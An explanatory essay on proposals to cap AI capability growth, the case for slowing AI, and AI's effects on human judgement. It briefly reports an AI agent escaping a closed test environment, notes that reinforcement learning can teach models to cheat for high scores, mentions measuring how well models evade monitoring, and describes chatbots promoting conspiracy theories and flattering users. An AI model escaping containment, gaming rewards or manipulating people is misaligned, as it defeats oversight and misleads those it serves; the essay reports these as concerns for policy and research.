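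According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies could loosen the proposed limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a company that stops alone falls behind. They say OpenAI's competitive position suffered in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

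They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a public promise gives critics something to hold a company to. But none of the companies has to stop until they agree on a specific limit and who will check that they keep to it.

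### Measuring AI by how well it predicts text

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 4 means they are as uncertain, on average, as a guess among four equally likely fragments, so a lower number is better.

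Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. Models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small changes in either measure can therefore accompany very large changes in what AI can do, which makes it hard to know where to set a limit.

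Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples, with each model's score on Anthropic's index of capability.

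| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to let their loss fall below 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A company can also change its loss by altering the mix of training material or the format of the test. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. One known danger of reinforcement learning is that a model rewarded for high scores learns to get them by cheating.

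Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that many planned AI laws assumed that progress came from larger pretraining, while companies were already improving models in other ways, such as having them reason for longer before answering.

Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, so Kaplan's examples are a reason not to rely on loss alone, but they are not a reason to reject limits. Kaplan also wants companies to coordinate. According to oaoage, he favours adding measures of overall capability, of how well models can evade monitoring and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends across companies but not the loss figures themselves. Kaplan therefore raises the possibility of independent evaluators working inside the companies.

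All these measures cover only AI, but if limits are supposed to loosen as human abilities grow, someone has to measure those abilities too. Tests with planted errors could measure some of them. For example, a regulator might let hospitals adopt a more capable diagnostic system only after their doctors have shown they can catch most of the current system's mistakes.

### A law that could limit the pace

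Congress could impose limits on companies that don't adopt them voluntarily. The draft SAFE AI Act is the first American bill to deal directly with the pace of AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this oversight power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

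The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. But at the growth rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, AI's total research effort would grow 125-fold in the 18 months before most of the other measures start.

American limits on AI would not apply to developers in other countries. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports hearing several speakers at an AI conference in October say that limits on AI's intelligence could be necessary. He concluded that no single company or country could impose them, that the means of enforcing them did not yet exist, and that the American government opposed them.

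### The case against slowing down

The most obvious objection to slowing AI is that it would delay the good AI could do. If a new cancer drug arrives two years late, some people die who would have lived. Limiting only the most capable new models would sacrifice less of this good, because most working-age people have yet to use the models that already exist. It could still delay the drug, though, because the most capable models are the most likely to discover it.

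In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports restraint but takes the objections seriously. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would slow AI development considerably as AI became very powerful, and that people should at least build the means to slow or stop it in case they need to. His main reason is the danger that AI could destroy or disempower humanity, not the everyday loss of skill and judgement.

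Governments could start by controlling computer chips, since advanced AI needs many of them and only a few suppliers provide them. Better algorithms are harder to control. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds every year. A rival that hid a stock of chips for three years could therefore do about 27 times as much with them by the end, if it had access to the latest algorithms. Algorithms would keep improving under a treaty, though perhaps more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

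Carlsmith also worries that international control of AI would concentrate power in a few hands, or that democracies would hold back while authoritarian governments did not. A pause can also make later change more sudden. If researchers keep finding better methods during a two-year halt, companies may release two years of progress within a few months of its end. For people trying to adapt, a slower, steady pace would be better than a stop followed by a jump.

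Time gained from a slowdown can also go unused. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards weren't ready two years after the AI Act came into force. A slowdown would not by itself stop students from copying answers, and many of the studies that found over-reliance and flattery used models that are already old. It would give researchers time to finish a six-month trial before the model they were testing became unavailable, but hospitals and schools would still have to decide whether to act on the results.

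### What Go players learned from a better player

Professional players of the board game Go have already spent a decade with AI that plays better than they do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Within a few years, anyone could study with a superhuman program at home.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare a player's chances of winning after each move with the chances after the program's preferred move. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were more likely to be good than new moves had been in the past.

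Some of the players' improvement was probably memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves by professional Go players and found that players improved most early in the game, when it is easiest to reuse a sequence learned from a program. Younger players improved more than older ones. But a player who had only memorised sequences would not know how to respond when her opponent played an unexpected move, and copying alone does not easily explain why players tried more new moves.

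Professional players study with AI but have to compete without it, so a player who relies on the program instead of thinking during practice soon loses games. The program also shows her immediately how much each mistake weakened her position. Few office workers have either advantage. Someone who writes reports with an AI assistant can usually use it for the next report too, and may never find out which paragraph misled her client.

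Go players didn't catch up with the programs, which still beat them easily, but people can learn to exploit a superior program's weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He slowly encircled a group of its stones while drawing its play elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to look for it, and Pelrine had learned to exploit it himself.

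### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI has also helped some people correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, while a comparison group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. The chatbot could answer the specific evidence each person found convincing, which a general leaflet can't do.

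The discussions reduced belief by about 20% on average, for example from 80% sure to about 64% sure, and the effect had not faded two months later. Most participants still leaned towards the theory, but about a quarter no longer did. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell a little. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments suggest that people were responding to evidence. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade people without facts, most of the effect disappeared. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Being persuaded by evidence is better for autonomy than most of the persuasion in earlier experiments, in which people followed moral advice whether or not it came with good reasons.

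The same method can also spread false beliefs. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the ordinary version had nearly the same effects. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies more highly than the one that argued against them. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

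So truth has an advantage if someone makes the chatbot stick to it, but people who want to win an election or sell a product may prefer not to. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which the methods that made AI models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people who learn how persuasive AI can be may become suspicious of every argument, including good ones. That suspicion would also make them harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory.

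### A machine that drafts the compromise

A group can disagree even when everyone has the facts right. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI mediator they had built for such cases. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

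More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. The groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms instead of just restating the majority's opinion. The researchers got similar results with a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

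The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so beating them was less of an achievement than it sounds. The researchers measured opinions when the deliberation ended, so nobody knows whether the groups stayed closer together. Group members also wrote to the machine rather than to each other. A village that settles a dispute over a wind farm this way may reach a good agreement without its people getting better at handling the next dispute themselves.

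But the mediator leaves much more of the decision to people than a chatbot that gives its own verdict does, because people supply the opinions and can reject the result. Whoever runs it could still tilt the drafts towards the outcome they want, and members who had never met might find this hard to notice.

### Moral advisers that ask questions

A program might also help a person work out what she thinks. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would learn a user's moral principles and tell her which choice fitted them best, without being affected by her tiredness or prejudice. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued for an assistant that would leave more of the reasoning to the user. They compared it to Socrates, because it would ask her what she means by her words, whether her facts are right and whether her conclusion follows, and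 then leave the decision to her.

Suppose a nurse suspects a colleague of stealing painkillers. An adviser that gives verdicts might tell her to report him. A Socratic one would ask exactly what she saw, what else could explain it, and whether she would be as suspicious if she liked him more. With no recommendation to accept, she would have to find her own reasons, and she might decide that she knows too little to accuse him but enough to ask for a stock check.

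Critics can object that this help would deepen the nurse's dependence. If a program prompts her every time she has a moral problem, she may stop examining her conscience without it. Like the toddlers' walking cart that Kant described, the program would be useful only if someone eventually took it away. A good teacher tries to make herself unnecessary, but a company that charges a monthly subscription has little reason to. Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude also showed that many users want a verdict, and a chatbot that answers every request for help with another question may soon lose them to one that gives verdicts.

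Questions can also steer people. If the assistant asks the nurse how losing his job would affect her colleague's children, she may keep quiet. If it asks what would happen to a patient whose painkillers he had replaced with water, she may report him. Both questions are fair, and either way she would probably feel that she had made up her own mind. Developers could reduce this risk by having the assistant raise considerations on each side, but somebody still has to decide which ones to include.

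Researchers could test whether people come to depend on AI for moral judgement. They could give one group an assistant that asks questions, another an assistant that gives verdicts, and a third no assistant. After six months, they would take the assistants away and ask everyone to explain how they would handle new dilemmas. If the first group did no better than the third, the questions would have helped people only while they had the assistant.

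### Which decisions can wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that people can't leave all their hardest problems to AI, even if it will soon be much wiser than they are, because some decisions come too early to delegate. They do accept leaving some kinds of work to AI. There is less point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search far faster.

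A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. Some researchers expect AI that can disrupt a society's reasoning to come before AI that can competently govern its effects, and the experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that such disruptive AI already exists. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to take over a country. Its citizens could not then use a wiser AI to regain power, because the group would control that AI too.

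Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising now that whichever gets superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, just as most people would rather have £200,000 than a one-in-five chance of £1 million. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make the promise and may have little reason to keep one it already made, so the agreement would need enforcement that the winner couldn't disable.

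Training people takes years. If people are still in charge when superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know. A member of parliament who has never thought about what to delegate to AI can't gain ten years' experience with the question in a weekend, even with an excellent tutor.

This argument is convincing about training and about agreements between rivals. It is weaker as a reason to decide everything early, because a rule made in ignorance can be hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this and suggest postponing some decisions until better advice is available. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, and AI could help them make the harder decision about settlement later.

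Waiting for better advice helps only if people then choose good advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and truthful AI, so competition will favour it. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the AI that flattered them more highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that government officials often choose human advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, even when they could listen to impartial experts. A minister who chose his AI the same way would get the advice he wanted to hear, even if wiser models were available.
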